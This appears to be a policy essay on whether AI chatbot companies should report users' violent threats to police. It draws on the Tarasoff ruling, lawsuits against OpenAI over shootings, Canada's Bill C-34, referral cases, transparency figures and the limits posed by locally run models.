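The best-known legal duty to warn applies to therapists. In 1969, a patient told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who briefly detained the man and let him go. Nobody warned her, and he killed her about two months later. In 1976, the California Supreme Court ruled that when a therapist knows or should know that a patient poses a serious danger to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. Many American states adopted some version of this duty, while others allow therapists to give a warning but don't require it.

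The court relied on the special relationship between a therapist and a patient. Without such a relationship, American law generally doesn't require anyone to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. It is unsettled whether an AI company has such a relationship with its users. A user may confide in a chatbot as he would in a therapist, but no professional has agreed to treat him, and the company may not know what he wrote.

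Some evidence suggests that the duty has also done harm. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that adopted such laws at different times and found that mandatory duties to warn raised homicides by about 5 percent. He suggested that patients might avoid treatment, or that therapists might avoid patients who seem dangerous. This is one study, and it depends on the assumption that homicide rates would otherwise have changed in the same way in every state. It is still a reason for caution, because an AI company that feared being sued could similarly ban anyone who sounded dangerous, and would then be unable to monitor them.

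Law360 reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the Florida State shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. The claim that it could not have known would be harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where employees had reviewed the attacker's account. But if courts held companies liable only for what their employees had read, a company could lower its legal risk by reviewing fewer conversations. Courts could avoid this by asking what a reasonable company would have noticed, which would require some agreement on how well companies can detect danger.

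The Tumbler Ridge suits have not yet produced an answer. Seven plaintiffs sued in California in April, and Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* puts the total at 37 after the September filings. On 18 September, Weichel reported that OpenAI had filed dozens of motions to dismiss, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia because the witnesses and records are there and the shooting involves the province's police, mental health care, gun regulation and schools. Three days later, British Columbia itself sued in San Francisco. If OpenAI's argument succeeds, Canadian courts would have to decide whether the company was negligent, and California's rule on therapists doesn't bind them.

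British Columbia wants compensation for its spending on the emergency response and recovery, including replacing the school. It also wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it detects and responds to threats of violence. TechSpot adds that Florida sued the company in June over several alleged harms, including the Florida State shooting. The state's attorney general had already opened a criminal investigation.

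A report to the police might have prevented the shooting, as the province claims, but that is hard to prove. The campus police in the Tarasoff case had a warning about the man and released him. About half of the 55 lone actors had some contact with the authorities while they were planning or preparing, and most of the 55 went on to attack. A referral would have let the Canadian police combine the chat log with whatever they already knew, but nobody can say what they would have done.

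### What Canada's bill would require

Canada's government introduced the Safe Social Media Act in June 2026. Ministers had pressed OpenAI on its failure to alert the police, but the bill doesn't require AI companies to report threats. House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would require a company to tell a new regulator what criteria and processes it uses, "if any", to decide when to notify the police. The company would also have to state how many notifications it made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. Most of this would become public, but not the circumstances. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes this as a duty of transparency rather than a duty to act.

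The bill is stricter about what the chatbot does. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure somebody, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where they can reach a person without delay. DLA Piper thinks this requirement is almost certainly a response to Tumbler Ridge. The referral would bring in another person, but many crisis lines specialise in suicide, and their staff may have little training for a caller who wants to kill someone else. Companies that break the rules could face penalties of up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 3 percent of global revenue, whichever is greater.

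The disclosure rules have a significant gap because they leave out cases in which a company considered telling the police and decided against it. OpenAI's June 2025 decision about the Tumbler Ridge account would not have been counted. The government could fix this by regulation, because the bill lets it add to the list of required information. A regulator would learn more about a company's threshold for telling the police from the number of referrals it rejected, with the reasons sorted into a few categories, than from the number it made.

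The bill may still change. A parliamentary committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November (Geist, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026). The minister responsible has since defended the bill before the committee and mentioned Tumbler Ridge, and MediaPolicy.ca expects changes (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). DLA Piper warned in June that the rules might take years to come into force even if Parliament passed them quickly.

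In 2025, California and New York passed laws that require companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. Neither law requires a company to tell the police about a threat to somebody else.

American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they find, but identifying threats of violence is quite a different task. Of the 15,079 child safety reports that Anthropic (2026) made in the first half of 2026, 84 percent came from software that recognises copies of known images. There is no list of known threats to compare a message with, and the same words may be a plan, a joke or a scene from a novel. A company that had to report every possible threat would probably protect itself by reporting a huge number of harmless people to the police.

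### Objections to more referrals

In one public case, from March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the case to local police, and they arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a report from the Korean news site iNews24. He had named a victim, a method and a time, so the case would probably have met the old threshold for a referral. But he also claimed to have bought several guns, and his lawyer later said he owned none.

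The second case, which Rijo (2026) describes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, is more troubling. Authorities in Brazil accuse a 36-year-old farmer of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI again told the FBI, which informed Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI passed on the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not tell whether the chatbot had encouraged him or treated the exchange as fiction. A company that makes a referral should provide both sides of the conversation.

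Both men had allegedly threatened a particular person close to them. Threat assessors take such threats more seriously than threats against strangers or public figures, and the police can protect a known victim. Referrals may help most in cases like these, although public debate concentrates on mass shootings.

Users lose privacy before any referral, because employees have to read conversations that users thought were private. The Pulitzer Center's article describes a woman who felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* objects that unclear duties and large penalties would give companies a strong incentive to protect themselves in ways that harm users. This is a fair criticism of a broad reporting duty, but the Canadian bill doesn't penalise a company for declining to refer someone. The bill does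 create indirect pressure, because no company will want to publish a low number of referrals in a year when one of its users attacks a school.

A wrongful police visit can be dangerous as well as humiliating. An officer who expects an armed attacker may meet someone who is frightened, mentally ill or asleep. The police may also visit the wrong person, because users can share accounts and a malicious person could type threats into someone else's account. AI companies have not published how often referrals lead the police to harmless people. They could reduce the risk by telling the police what they know and what they have only inferred, and by asking for a welfare check instead of an armed response when the evidence is weak.

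Users may also stop confiding in chatbots if they expect a visit from the police. Suppose that 100 people planning attacks confide in a chatbot and the company refers 10 of them to the police. If doubling the referral rate to 20 percent makes 30 of the 100 stop confiding, the company refers 14. It would refer fewer than before only if more than half stopped confiding, which seems unlikely because few of the lone actors in the case studies took precautions to keep their plots secret. But some distressed people who were never going to attack would also stop confiding, and some of them might have calmed down or accepted help during the conversation. There are far more of these people than attackers, so the harm to them could outweigh the benefit of the extra referrals.

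Police overload is a smaller problem at present. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, or two or three a day worldwide. That could change if every AI company adopted a loose threshold, or if a law punished companies for missing a case. Officers who receive many poor reports will learn to ignore them, so a company that refers too many people could make its best referrals less effective.

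### What the companies publish

The table shows the two companies' published figures. All except the referrals cover January to June 2026. OpenAI's figures come mostly from its *Trust & transparency* page.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned, all reasons | 11.4 million | Not given |
| Appeals against bans | 398,000 | Not given |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 42,000 | Not given |
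| Accounts banned over violence | Not given | Not given |
| Child safety reports | 15,079 | 126,597 |
| Referrals over violence | Not given | More than 200 (July to September) |

According to Anthropic, about 3.5 percent of its bans led to an appeal, and about 11 percent of appeals succeeded. These figures don't show how often the company wrongly bans someone for planning violence, because they combine every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, and most banned users don't appeal. Anthropic also refers users to the police, at least occasionally. In a consultant's blog post, *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counts two referrals within six weeks, one of them over an alleged threat to the company's chief executive, and finds no published threshold for either.

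OpenAI also publishes how often governments ask it for information. It requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives American police the content of conversations, except in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI reports that it received 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026 and 10 in the previous six months. It disclosed data in response to one of those 10. These figures count requests from the authorities, so they provide little evidence of how well the company finds dangerous users itself.

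The referral figure is hard to interpret. OpenAI claims its referrals help disrupt violent plots, but as Rijo points out, it hasn't said which countries or agencies received them, how many concerned threats to a particular person, how many led to an arrest, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. More referrals could mean better detection, a looser threshold or more users.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, with data on violence prevention and the effectiveness of its safeguards. It hasn't committed to particular figures, but the most useful would be the number of users banned over violence, how many of those it considered referring to the police, how many it referred, and what the police found. A company could also ask the police to tell it when someone they arrest for an attack had an account that it had banned or cleared, since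 it would otherwise learn of the cases it missed only from the news.

### Models that run on a user's own computer

None of these measures works against someone who runs an open-weight model on his own computer, because he has no account to ban and nobody reviews what he writes. Canada's bill wouldn't change this, because it defines a chatbot service as one that communicates over the internet through a publicly accessible website or app.

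If companies refer more users to the police, more people will have a reason to switch to models that no company monitors. Probably few lone attackers would make the effort, since hardly any of those in the case studies are known to have protected their data. But the ones who did would tend to be more disciplined and capable. To find them, the police would have to rely on friends and relatives, sellers of weapons and materials, and whatever the attackers revealed elsewhere.
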